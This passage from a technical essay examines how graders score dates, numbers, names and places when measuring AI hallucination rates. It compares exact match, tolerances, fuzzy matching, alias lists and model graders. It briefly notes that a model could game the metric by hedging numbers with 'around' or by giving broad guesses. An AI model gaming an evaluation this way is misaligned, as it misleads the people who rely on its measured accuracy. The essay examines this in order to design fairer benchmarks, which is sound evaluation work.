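The reference answer for how long Bhagwati served was 1 year and 161 days. Haas and colleagues report that the original SimpleQA grader rejected a response that gave both dates correctly but a total of 1 year and 162 days. Their revised reference answer accepts 1 year and 160 to 162 days, where 160 leaves out both the first and last day. A question writer can also prevent the problem by adding "counting both the first and last day". Stating how to count is better than accepting a range when the duration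 is short, because one day matters more, and when the question asks only for years. Bhagwati served in two calendar years but completed only one full year, and allowing one year either way would accept an answer of zero.

### Reading the number

As with dates, the grader first has to recognise the same number in different forms. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader that accepts only "4" and so marks "4.00" wrong. The meaning of punctuation can also vary by country, so "1.500" is fifteen hundred in Norway but one and a half in Britain.

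The scorer in *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) handles questions about amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law. It reads Norwegian and English number separators, ignores words such as "kr" and "prosent", and recognizes Norwegian number words from 0 to 99 when the answer line has no digits. It labels refusals uninterpretable, along with answers in which it finds no number or more than one.

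Strict parsing can make a model look better as well as worse. In Nicolaysen's first run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 stated a wrong or outdated value in 5.6% of its answers, against 52.9% for the newer Opus 5.5. But 94.0% of Haiku's answers were uninterpretable, and it was correct on 0.5% of the questions, while Opus was correct on 46.7%. Of the 53 Haiku answers that the scorer could parse, 49 were wrong. A low hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without checking how many responses the scorer could parse.

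Graders also differ in how they treat units. The instructions in *MemPilot* treat "0.5", "1/2" and "50%" as the same answer. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026), which covers finance questions, tells its grader to reject by default an equivalent amount in a unit other than the one required. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a financial grader that its developers had to revise after problems with signs, units and precision. The new version allows conversions that the context supports, and keeps minus signs so that a loss doesn't match a profit of the same size. For a hallucination rate, accepting correct conversions is the better rule. A model that correctly gives a distance in kilometres when the question asked for miles has failed to follow the requested format, but it hasn't stated a wrong fact.

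Ranges can follow the same rule as incomplete dates. In *DefAn*, two of Gemini's answers about Kobe University's rank were "801 - 1000" and "601-650". The correct rank, 386, lies outside both ranges, so both answers are incorrect. "351–400" would be true but less precise than the question asked for, so it should be graded not attempted. *DefAn*'s formula has no such grade and would presumably count that answer as a hallucination.

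Approximate numbers are harder to score fairly. Wei and colleagues use the example of a paper with "120k" (120,000) citations. Their grader marks "100k" incorrect but "around 100k" not attempted, because the vaguer answer neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Under that rule, a model that gets 30 out of 100 number questions wrong could cut its hallucination rate from 30% to zero by putting "around" before every number. The rule also fits poorly with SimpleQA's treatment of hedged names, where a wrong answer is still marked incorrect if the model adds "I think". A simpler approach is to ignore "around" and judge the number under whatever rule applies to the question.

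### Three rules for near misses

Exact match marks a single number wrong even if it is only slightly off. The original SimpleQA rule requires a response to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, which is the last digit meant to carry information. In "120k" this is the 2, so answers that round to 120k are correct. Wei and colleagues accept 115k and 124k and reject 113k. SimpleQA Verified instead gives each question its own tolerance, a range around the reference number within which an answer counts as correct.

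The following examples are from Haas and colleagues, except the 124k and 1.75 m responses, which are from the original SimpleQA prompt. The accepted range is from SimpleQA Verified.

| Question | Reference | Response | Exact match | Last significant figure | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Edinburgh Castle, 2018 | 2,111,578 | 2,111,532 | incorrect | incorrect | correct (2,006,000 to 2,217,157) |
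| UN Volunteers, 2019 | 8,282 | 8,333 | incorrect | incorrect | correct (8,199 to 8,365) |
| Length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour | 105 km | 103 km | incorrect | incorrect | correct (103 to 107 km) |
| Citations of a well-known AI paper | 120k | 124k | incorrect | correct | incorrect (118k to 122k) |
| A person's height | 1.73 m | 1.75 m | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect (1.72 to 1.74 m) |

The hallucination rate for these five responses is 100% under exact match, 80% under the significant-figure rule and 40% with ranges. All five are near misses, so the rates would differ much less in a normal test.

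The weakness of the significant-figure rule is that its strictness depends on how the reference answer is written. "120k" allows an error of about 4%, but the Edinburgh Castle figure has seven significant figures, so a response that is off by a single visitor is wrong. Zeros at the end of a number make this worse because they may or may not be significant. For "100 million", the rule accepts 99.5 to 100.5 million if the number has three significant figures, but 50 to 150 million if it has one.

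This ambiguity affects real grades. Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each response ten times to find unreliable grades, then looked at the responses with the most disagreement. One was about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour. The reference answer was 200, and the model had answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. That is correct if the reference has one significant figure, since 180 rounds to 200, but incorrect if it has three.

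The example answers in the prompts don't follow the rule consistently. The original SimpleQA prompt lists 1.75 as acceptable for a height of 1.73 m, which the rule would reject. Jackson and colleagues kept that example. Their prompt also marks "100.2 million" correct for "100 million", but "28.1 million" only partially correct for "28", on the grounds that it is too detailed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), for example, still uses the rule.

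### Setting a tolerance for each question

Haas and colleagues removed the significant-figure rule from the prompt and wrote an accepted range into each numeric reference answer that needed one. They chose the ranges with the following scheme:

| Kind of answer | Tolerance | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, codes and clear data errors | excluded as not a meaningful quantity | 16 (8%) |
| Counts of up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | exact value only | 89 (44%) |
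| Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | about ±1% | 84 (42%) |
| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000 | about ±5% | 12 (6%) |

For example, the response to the Edinburgh Castle question was 46 visitors short of the reference answer, an error of about 0.002%. The old grader marked it incorrect, just as it would have marked an answer of 50,000, but it is correct under the new range.

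Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, which means the new ranges changed about 20 responses from incorrect to correct. Its overall hallucination rate therefore fell by about two percentage points. Only the 201 number questions the scheme covers could change, so the rate on number questions must have fallen by about ten points. Anyone comparing numbers with dates or names needs to know which rule the grader used. Haas and colleagues report this change for only one model, so it's unclear whether other models would gain as much.

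If the range is written down, the grader also doesn't have to judge what is close enough, which language models do poorly. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares language models' marking with a human's. The models sometimes rejected answers that differed from the textbook value only because of normal rounding or unit conversion. When given the correct solution, they accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more acceptable ones, 12 instead of 9.

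### The case against tolerance

The Edinburgh Castle question asks for the "exact number" of visitors, and 2,111,532 is not that number, so a reader who copied it into a report would publish a false figure. The ±5% range also accepts answers that are much further off. The castle had about 2.06 million visitors in 2017 and about 2.20 million in 2019, and both figures fall inside the range for 2018, so a model that gave the figure for either of those years would be marked correct.

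A wide range can also reward guessing. Suppose a model guesses the castle's annual visitor count by picking a number at random between 1.5 and 2.5 million. The guess has a 21% chance of falling within the accepted range, compared with 4% if the tolerance were ±1%. The same concern applies to population figures. Every model in *DefAn* fails on these under a matching procedure with no stated tolerance. A generous range would probably produce some correct answers, but not all of them would reflect knowledge of the census.

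Some numbers should be scored with no tolerance. A 1% tolerance on Kobe University's rank would accept answers from 383 to 389, including the ranks of other universities. Jackson and colleagues require section numbers, version numbers and other identifiers to match exactly, and their grader marks "1.5" incorrect when the software version is 1.5.0. Years should also match exactly, since 1% of 1968 is almost 20 years. *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about data tables, applies a flat 5% tolerance to numerical values, which would be unusable for questions about ranks and years. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) more sensibly requires exact matches for years and whole-number counts and allows a small tolerance for ratios, percentages and rounded decimals.

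Even among ordinary quantities, the size of a number is a poor guide to how much error to allow. Applied literally, the scheme in SimpleQA Verified allows an error of 100 on a reference answer of 10,000 but 500 on one of 10,001. It also puts coordinates in the ±1% group, although a percentage makes little sense for them, because 1% of a latitude of 50° is about 55 kilometres on the ground, while 1% of a latitude of 1° is about one kilometre. The researchers seem to have used judgement, though, because the range for the Cape Town race is nearly ±2%, wider than the scheme suggests.

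It would be better to base the tolerance on the reasons correct answers might differ. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on biological data, does this, and it distinguishes an absolute tolerance, |response − reference| ≤ ε, from a relative one, which divides the difference by the size of the reference. In one example, the correct number of cells after filtering is 1,374,915, and the grader allows an absolute error of 50 because reasonable choices about the order of filtering can change the count by about that much. A ±5% tolerance would have allowed an error of more than 68,000. For a factual question, the tolerance can be based on how far reliable sources disagree. If they all give 2,111,578, there is no reason to accept 2,010,000.

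For figures that change every year, the benchmark can also store the values for neighbouring years. Nicolaysen does this for Norwegian law, and labels a response "outdated" if it matches an earlier value instead of the one in force on the date in the question. This only works if the match has to be nearly exact, because with a wide tolerance a response could match the values for more than one year.

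When the right tolerance is debatable, an evaluator can grade the same responses at several. *EvoSkill* (2026), a method for improving AI agents, scores numbers at tolerances of 0, 1, 2.5, 5 and 10% and takes a weighted average that favours the strict ones. The Edinburgh Castle response would fail at 0% and pass at the other four, for a score of 0.70. *EvoSkill* treats anything below 0.8 as a failure, so only an exact answer passes. Publishing the result at each tolerance is more informative than averaging them. If a model's hallucination rate on number questions is 60% with exact match, 50% at ±1% and 48% at ±5%, most of its errors are larger than 5%, and widening the tolerance from ±1% to ±5% makes little difference.

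## Scoring names and places

A grader can accept a number that falls within a set tolerance of the reference answer, but for a name or place it has to decide whether the answer and the reference refer to the same person or place. Spelling is only weak evidence for that. "G. P. Thomson" is only two letters away from "J. J. Thomson", but he was a different physicist, J. J.'s son. An answer of "Joseph John Thomson" would be correct, even though it looks much less like "J. J. Thomson".

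### Simple rules fail in both directions

Exact match is too strict for names, and accepting any response that shares a whole word with the reference answer is too loose.

| Case | Reference answer | Exact match wrongly rejects | Shared-word rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Timothy Donald Cook | Tim Cook | James Cook |
| Initials | J. J. Thomson | Joseph John Thomson | G. P. Thomson |
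| Surname only | Marie Curie | Curie | Pierre Curie |
| Transliteration | Hussein bin Talal (king of Jordan) | Husayn ibn Talal | Hassan bin Talal (his brother) |
| Married name | Hillary Clinton | Hillary Rodham | Bill Clinton |
| Stage name | Lady Gaga | Stefani Germanotta | Lady Antebellum |
| Title of a work | Birdman | Birdman or (The Unexpected Virtue of Ignorance) | Birdman of Alcatraz |
| Several valid people | Eric Cornell | Carl Wieman | Eric Cornell and Albert Einstein |

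Whether a short form is enough depends on the question. "Curie" is a complete answer to who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, because Marie Curie won it alone, but not to which of the Curies died in a street accident in 1906. Similarly, the grading prompt from Haas and colleagues accepts "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife, because the question already implies the surname.

If a question asks for several people, one wrong name makes the response incorrect. The prompt's example is "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as an answer to a question about Obama's children. Under the same prompt, a response that offers several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. Without this rule, a model could list five names and be marked correct whenever one of them was right.

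### Fuzzy matching

Fuzzy string matching is a common way to allow for spelling variants. *DefAn* uses it, through a Python package called fuzzywuzzy, on responses that ignore the requested format. A basic version has three steps:

1. Count the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one name into the other. This is the edit distance, d.
2. Convert it to a similarity score, 1 − d/L, where L is the number of characters in the longer name, including spaces.
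3. Accept the response if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

For example, the grading prompt from Jackson and colleagues treats "Hyong Won Chong" as a harmless misspelling of "Hyung Won Chung". Two replacements turn one into the other, and each name has 15 characters, so the score is 1 − 2/15, or 0.87. Here is that pair with five others:

| Reference answer | Response | Same person? | Edit distance | Similarity |
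|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyung Won Chung | Hyong Won Chong | yes | 2 | 0.87 |
| J. J. Thomson | G. P. Thomson | no | 2 | 0.85 |
| Hussein bin Talal | Hassan bin Talal | no | 3 | 0.82 |
| Hussein bin Talal | Husayn ibn Talal | yes | 5 | 0.71 |
| J. J. Thomson | Joseph John Thomson | yes | 8 | 0.58 |
| Timothy Donald Cook | Tim Cook | yes | 11 | 0.42 |

No threshold separates the right people from the wrong ones. At 0.86, the grader rejects both wrong people but also three of the four correct responses. At 0.80, it accepts both wrong people and still rejects the same three correct responses. It accepts "Husayn ibn Talal" only when the threshold is lowered to about 0.70, and his brother Hassan scores well above that. Some packages use a different formula, but the wrong brother still scores higher. If a replacement counts as two edits and the score is 1 minus the distance divided by the combined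 length of the names, Husayn scores 0.79 and Hassan 0.85.

*DefAn*'s description of this step gives no threshold, so readers can't tell which of these responses it would accept.

Fuzzy matching can still produce a plausible overall hallucination rate, because the right answers it rejects and the wrong answers it accepts partly cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 name questions and gets 60 right. Of those 60 answers, 45 match the reference exactly, nine have small spelling differences and score above 0.80, and six use nicknames or expanded initials and score below 0.80. Four of the 40 wrong answers are near-identical names that also score above 0.80. The true hallucination rate is 40%. Exact match gives 55%, and fuzzy matching at 0.80 gives 42% but grades ten of the 100 answers incorrectly.

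### How many right answers exact match rejects

In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), Bulian, Buck and colleagues asked people to compare models' answers with reference answers from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The raters judged 55% of the pairs that didn't match exactly to be equivalent, meaning that the model's answer kept all the relevant information in the reference and added nothing misleading. The order matters, since a full name can always replace a surname but the reverse isn't always true.

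For the most accurate of the three models, exact match marked 10.2% of answers wrong, while the human raters marked 3.2% wrong. For the least accurate, the figures were 28.4% and about 17%. Exact match therefore roughly tripled the error rate of the most accurate model but less than doubled that of the least accurate. As models improve, a larger share of exact-match errors is likely to be differences in wording.

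These models copied their answers from a passage, which keeps the wording close to the reference. The gap can be much larger when a model writes freely. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked twelve systems by hand on 301 questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT was right 12.6% of the time by exact match and 71.4% of the time according to human judges. When the prompt included 64 sample questions and answers, its exact match score rose to 33.9% but its score from the judges rose only to 75.8%, so the samples mostly taught the model how to phrase its answers. The two InstructGPT setups ranked last by exact match, but the judges ranked the one with samples first.

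More than half of the mismatches were different ways of saying the same thing, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Both studies cover many kinds of answers, so their figures don't measure the effect on names alone.

### Alias lists

Many of these variants are known in advance, so a benchmark can store them in an alias list, which contains the other names that count as correct for a question. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) built such lists from Freebase, a large database of people, places and things. They looked up each reference answer, copied every alias in its entry, and accepted a response that exactly matched any of them. For TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, they mainly used aliases that its creators had collected from Wikipedia.

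| Dataset | Reference answers with aliases | Accepted answers per question | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88% | 1.0 → 14.0 | 49.9% | 54.7% |
| Natural Questions | 72% | 1.7 → 13.0 | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| SQuAD | 32% | 1.0 → 5.6 | 18.9% | 19.6% |

The models always gave an answer, so every answer marked wrong counted as a hallucination. Accepting aliases of the correct answer therefore lowered the hallucination rate on TriviaQA from 50.1% to 45.3%. The drop was largest on TriviaQA because 93% of its answers are named people, places or things. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, Wikipedia aliases raised exact match by 4.8 points, while Freebase aliases raised it by only 2.4.

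Si and colleagues then checked 150 answers that had changed from wrong to right, 50 from each dataset, and judged 145 of them correct. One debatable answer was "Rufus", for who sang "Tell Me Something Good", where the reference was "Rufus and Chaka Khan". Chaka Khan was the band's singer, so the shorter answer leaves out a name that some readers would want.

Another way to collect aliases is to use the text of links between Wikipedia pages, since writers refer to the same article in many ways. In *'Tis but Thy Name*, Huang (2022) gathered millions of pairs of article titles and link texts. Some link texts are ordinary words that don't name the article's subject, so Huang removed dictionary words that linked to named things. In a check of 50 pairs, this raised the share of correct labels from 91% to 98%. But half the pairs were deliberate mismatches with names from other articles, which are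 easy to label correctly. If all the errors were among the supposed aliases, about 18% of those were wrong before filtering and 4% after.

A missing alias raises the hallucination rate, and a wrong one lowers it by accepting false answers. Si and colleagues also used aliases to find extra training examples for their models, and 16 of the 50 they checked from SQuAD were wrong. One question asked which city in France a torch relay started from, and "France" was listed as an alias of Paris. Another asked for the nickname of Everton football club, and the aliases for "the people's club" included "Everton F. C." Both aliases repeat part of the question, so removing aliases that do this would fix both cases with almost no downside.

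Alias lists also go out of date. The Freebase entry for Sun Life Stadium near Miami listed five older names, including Joe Robbie Stadium and Land Shark Stadium, but not Hard Rock Stadium, its name since 2016. *DefAn* asks each question in many wordings, which multiplies the effect of any gap or mistake. With 15 wordings, one missing alias can cause 15 correct answers to be counted as hallucinations.

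### Why places need more than a list of names

Places have aliases too, but they also lie inside one another, share names and change countries.

| Case | Question | Reference answer | Exact match wrongly rejects | A looser rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | What city is OpenAI headquartered in? | San Francisco, California | San Francisco | California (shared word) |
| Renamed place | What was Beijing previously known as? | Peking | Jicheng | Beijing (alias list) |
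| Shared name | In which town did the event take place? | Berlin, Massachusetts | Berlin, MA | Berlin, Germany (shared word) |
| Historic borders | In which country was Immanuel Kant born? | Prussia | Kingdom of Prussia | Russia (fuzzy matching) |
| Venue and city | Which stadium hosted the 1994 World Cup final? | Rose Bowl, Pasadena | Rose Bowl | Pasadena (shared word) |

"Russia" is one letter short of "Prussia" and scores 0.86 against it. Kant's birthplace, Königsberg, was in Prussia but is now the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a question about a historical figure should ask for either the country at the time or the present-day country. The Beijing question that Kamalloo and colleagues discuss has a similar problem, because "Peking" and "Beijing" are interchangeable in most questions but not in one that asks for an earlier name.

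Shared names can cause errors even before grading, when a benchmark builder looks up the reference answer in a database. Yona and colleagues found several possible entries for about 30% of the names they looked up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. "Berlin" matched the German capital and places in Ohio, Massachusetts and Maryland. They chose the entry with the lowest identification number, which was sometimes the wrong one, such as the Los Angeles neighbourhood for a question about the author of *Hollywood*. They later removed 1,409 questions, 9.5% of the dataset, because the descriptions did not seem to fit. Storing "Berlin, Massachusetts" instead of "Berlin" prevents the problem when the question writer knows which place is meant.

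Generic words such as "County", "Lake" and "University" shouldn't count towards a match. One of Jackson and colleagues' grading examples asks which Arkansas county contained a farm in a court case. The reference answer is "Faulkner County", and their prompt marks "Polk County" incorrect.

Local usage can also make the correct answer unclear. The 1994 World Cup final was played in Pasadena, a separate city in the Los Angeles area, but many accounts place it in Los Angeles. If a question asks for the host city, the benchmark builder has to decide in advance whether to accept both answers.

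### Storing answers from specific to general

A true answer can also be broader than the reference. In GRANOLA QA, Yona and colleagues use ordered reference answers for dates, and the same method works for names and places. When the question is where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England", in that order. All three count as accurate, and "England" gets the lowest informativeness score.

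Google's PaLM 2-L wrote the broader answers in the lists, working from questions in an existing dataset and short descriptions from Wikidata. The lists cover 12,452 questions, with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a manual check of 124 questions, every added answer was true, but 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represented a singer, and 9% were in the wrong order.

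In ordinary use, 49.5% of PaLM 2-L's responses matched the most specific answer and another 5.6% matched only a broader one. Accepting broader answers therefore lowers the hallucination rate from 50.5% to 44.9%. The change is small because the model rarely gave broad answers, even when it couldn't get the details right.

The researchers also tested ways to make PaLM 2-M, a smaller model, more cautious. In ordinary use, it was wrong on about 50% of questions. Telling it that it could say "I don't know" cut this to 35–37%, and it abstained on about 20%. Their method of combining several sampled responses reduced errors to about the same level, but the model abstained on 7% of questions and gave broad, correct answers to about 20%. This difference can't be seen from the hallucination rate alone.

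Yona and colleagues acknowledge that broad answers are easier to guess. A model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person. Grading a true but overly broad answer as not attempted, like an incomplete date, is therefore safer. Suppose that, out of 100 questions about birth cities, a model gives the right city for 50, only the right country for 20 and a wrong place for 30. The share of incorrect responses is 30% whether the 20 broad answers count as correct or not attempted, but grading them as not attempted keeps them out of the accuracy figure. With exact match and no third grade, they would count as incorrect, and the share would be 50%.

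*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic measure of how specific a text is, trained on the GRANOLA data. The paper points out that these ordered lists don't follow fixed levels such as city, state and country. "England" appears 487 times, at different positions depending on the question, so the same answer can earn different informativeness scores.

Ellinger and colleagues also tested six models on 16,689 questions from four datasets, and found that reference answers tended to be more specific when the models were wrong. On their 100-point scale, where higher means broader, reference answers averaged 59 for correct responses and 46 for incorrect ones. Some of this difference probably reflects the choice of datasets, because two of them, SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, have specific answers and questions chosen to be hard.

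In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) apply the idea to long texts by replacing low-confidence claims with vaguer ones. They note that GRANOLA's informativeness score only works for comparing alternative answers to the same question. Their own measure estimates how far a claim narrows down the possibilities, for example from all people to those born in London, so it can compare unrelated claims. Grading single-answer questions doesn't require this measure, only knowing which level of detail the question asks for.

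### A rule for names and a rule for places

For names, the grader first compares the response with the reference answer and its aliases, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and accents. If nothing matches, a person or language model uses the question to decide who or what the response refers to, whatever its fuzzy-match score.

- **Correct:** the response identifies the right person or work, in any spelling or form of the name, and adds no wrong name.
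- **Incorrect:** it names someone or something else, even alongside the right answer.
- **Not attempted:** it fits more than one candidate, or gives only some of the names the question asks for.

For places, the benchmark stores the whole chain, such as Rose Bowl, Pasadena, California, United States, and marks the level the question asks for.

- **Correct:** the response gives the place at that level, under any name the question allows.
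- **Not attempted:** it gives only a place from another level of the chain, such as "California" when the question asks for the city.
- **Incorrect:** it gives a place outside the chain, such as "Dallas".

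## Turning a free-form response into a grade

A model often responds with more than a bare date or name, such as a full sentence, a hedge, a choice of two answers or a challenge to the question. Before applying a matching rule, a grader has to find the answer in the response, a step called claim extraction. It also needs a policy for responses that have no single answer. Evaluators use either fixed rules or another language model for these steps, and the choice can change the measured hallucination rate by tens of percentage points.

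### Grading with rules

*DefAn* uses rules. Its program works in four steps:

1. **Clean-up.** The program removes punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and converts dates to one format.
2. **Direct match.** If the response follows the requested format, the program compares it with the reference answer.
3. **Extraction.** If it doesn't, the program searches the response for the right kind of fact. For names and places it uses spaCy, a software package that labels the people, organizations and locations in a text. For dates and numbers it uses regular expressions.
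4. **Comparison.** The program compares what it found with the reference answer and uses fuzzy matching to allow for small differences in wording.

Rules avoid the biases of model graders and the slowness of human ones. They also cost almost nothing to run and always give the same grade to the same response. Anyone can rerun them years later, whereas a company may have withdrawn the language model that did the original grading.

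Each clean-up step can introduce errors. Most lists of stop words include "not", so removing stop words can turn "not Berlin" into "Berlin". The band name "The Who" can disappear because both words are on most lists. Removing punctuation turns 1.73 into 173 unless the program parses numbers first.

Extraction errors also affect some models more than others. In *DefAn*'s Census domain, the small open model Zephyr did not follow the requested format in any response, while Gemini 1.0 Pro failed to follow it in about 1%. The program therefore had to extract nearly all of Zephyr's answers from longer text but could compare nearly all of Gemini's directly. This did not affect their scores there because both models got every Census question wrong. In other domains, extraction errors could account for part of the gap between two models.

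*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured how far simple grading rules can distort results. People judged 141 short answers from two models and found 26 wrong, a hallucination rate of 18%. Exact match accepted none of the wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 right ones, which would put the rate at 52%. Accepting any response that contained the reference answer rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones, for a rate of 30%.

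More carefully written patterns do better but are still too strict. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven models on 444 questions from 2002 whose reference answers are regular expressions. Accuracy measured by matching these expressions was, on average, 9.9 percentage points lower than accuracy measured by having people judge the same answers.

### Grading with a language model

Wei and colleagues use ChatGPT to grade responses to SimpleQA. Their prompt defines the three grades, gives examples of each (mostly about the names of Barack Obama's children) and adds notes on numbers, typing errors and missing details. The question, the reference answer and the response come last. ChatGPT replies with a single letter: A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. The grader reads the whole response, so there is no separate extraction step.

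The main argument for a model grader is that it can use the question and the rest of the sentence to interpret an answer. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, exact match rejected 493 answers that people considered right. About a tenth of these had the reference answer inside an explanatory sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". When used as graders, OpenAI's InstructGPT rejected only 149 of the 493, and GPT-4 rejected 137.

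A model grader may also use its own knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally did this when grading. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) explicitly allows it, but only sparingly. This can let the grader accept a true answer when the reference is wrong. But two graders with different knowledge can disagree, and a grader may make the same factual error as the model it is grading. For a reproducible rate, it is better for the grader to follow the reference answers and flag any that look wrong for a person to check.

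Rules and models also work well together. Feng and colleagues found that a model grader that saw only the reference answers accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, out of 624, so matches were usually safe to accept. A program can accept responses that consist only of the reference answer and pass the rest to a model.

### Six responses, graded four ways

Suppose the question is "In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" and the reference answer is 1911. The table compares two simple rules with the original SimpleQA prompt and the revised prompt from SimpleQA Verified. One rule takes the first year in the response as the answer, and the other accepts the response if any year in it matches the reference. The grades in the last two columns are based on the wording of the prompts, and a real grader could give different ones.

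| Response | First year | Any year | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1911" | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| "After her physics prize in 1903, she won the chemistry prize in 1911." | incorrect | correct | correct | correct |
| "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain." | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| "It was either 1903 or 1911." | incorrect | correct | incorrect | not attempted |
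| "Marie Curie never won the chemistry prize." | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| "1911. She shared it with her husband." | correct | correct | unclear | correct |
| **Hallucination rate** | **50%** | **17%** | **33% or 50%** | **17%** |

The any-year rule and the revised prompt give the same rate, but only the rule gives credit for "either 1903 or 1911". The rule would also accept "It was 1903, not 1911", which both prompts would mark incorrect.

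The denial has no year to extract, so both rules mark it incorrect. *DefAn* treats denials the same way in its Kobe University example. But a program that marks every response without a match as wrong will also count "I don't know" as a hallucination. To avoid this, it has to first look for phrases that signal an abstention.

Sometimes the right answer is to deny the question's premise. Alansari and Luqman ask what year the singer Mohammed Abdu performed with Umm Kulthum. They never performed together, so the reference answer is "None", and a response that gives a year is a hallucination. A rule that only checks for years can't grade this question.

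Marie Curie won the 1911 prize alone, so the last response adds a false remark to a correct answer. The original prompt is ambiguous about how to grade this. One line rules out only information that contradicts the reference answer, which here is just a year, but another line, about hedged answers, requires the response to contain no incorrect information.

### How SimpleQA Verified found the hard cases

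The repeated gradings that Haas and colleagues used to find weaknesses in the original prompt ran at a temperature of 2.0, a setting that makes a model's output much more random. The responses with the most disagreement between their ten grades showed four recurring patterns:

- **A right answer with additions.** Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he had served until May 1950.
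- **An approximate number**, which the question-specific tolerances now cover.
- **A failed search.** Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, a model replied that it couldn't find him and suggested that he might have played at a lower level.
- **A soft refusal.** Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show doesn't give an exact number. The reference answer is 7.

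The grades differed on whether the answer was right in the first two patterns, and on whether the model had attempted an answer in the other two.

The revised prompt makes three changes that affect these cases. The grader judges only the part of the response that answers the question and ignores the rest unless it contradicts the reference answer. If a response mentions several candidates, the grader marks the one the response commits to. If it commits to none, the grade is "not attempted". The new examples also include more kinds of non-answer, such as "I cannot find any information", which count as "not attempted". A flat denial, such as a statement that Obama has no children, still counts as "incorrect".

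Changing how the grading prompt treats uncommitted lists can lower a model's hallucination rate even if its responses stay the same. If 5 of a model's 100 responses are such lists, and the original prompt marks them all incorrect, the revised prompt lowers the rate by five percentage points. The new rule seems fairer, because "either 1903 or 1911" is true if one of the years is right. "1903 and 1911" should still be marked incorrect, because it asserts a wrong year along with the right one.

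Grading the same response repeatedly reveals only unstable grades. If a grader gives the same wrong grade all ten times, there is no disagreement to prompt a person to read the response. Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction between errors that vary from run to run and errors that recur every time. Averaging several runs reduces only the errors that vary, so a person still needs to check some of the responses on which every run agreed.

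### Wrong side remarks

Under the revised prompt, false statements that have nothing to do with the reference answer don't count. A model could give the right year and then invent the prize money, the venue and the other nominees, and its response would still count as correct. This makes the rate a more reliable measure of single facts, but it is no longer the share of responses without errors.

HalluScore's rates of partial hallucination give some idea of how much this leaves out. The paper lists them for 17 models as percentages between 0.00 and 0.04, but one response out of 827 would be 0.12%. The figures are almost certainly fractions, so the real range is 0% to about 4%. For Claude Opus, 33% of responses had a factual hallucination in the main answer, and about 3% more had a right answer with an invented detail.

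The models in that test had instructions to answer briefly, so the share could well be higher for ordinary chatbot answers. An evaluator who cares about side remarks can also ask the grader whether anything else in the response is false, and report that result separately. The stored reference answer doesn't cover side remarks, so the grader needs another source to check them.

### How often model graders are wrong

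Wei and colleagues read 300 SimpleQA responses, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. They call this an informal check.

Earlier graders were much less reliable, especially with long answers. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues had InstructGPT grade its own answers to 301 questions. Its grades gave an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 71.4% from human graders. Of the wrong answers, 47 contained unsupported statements, often in long responses. InstructGPT marked 30 of these as correct, and GPT-4 marked 9 as correct.

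More recent studies mostly find that model graders agree closely with people on short answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 responses from five datasets without seeing Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades. The grader agreed with one of them on 98.8% of responses and with the other on 96.2%, while the two people agreed with each other on 97.5%. On the 80 SimpleQA responses, the two people always agreed, and the grader differed from them on two. The grader showed no sign of favouring its own answers over GPT-4o's.

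*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares two graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on 4,160 responses, and they agreed on 98.2%. That suggests the choice of grader matters little, but it doesn't show that either is right, because two models can make the same mistake.

Other checks found more errors. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* reports that its grader was about 92% accurate on short answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o's grades for wordier responses matched one person's on 90.2% of them and another's on 86.0%, while the two people agreed with each other on 95.7%.

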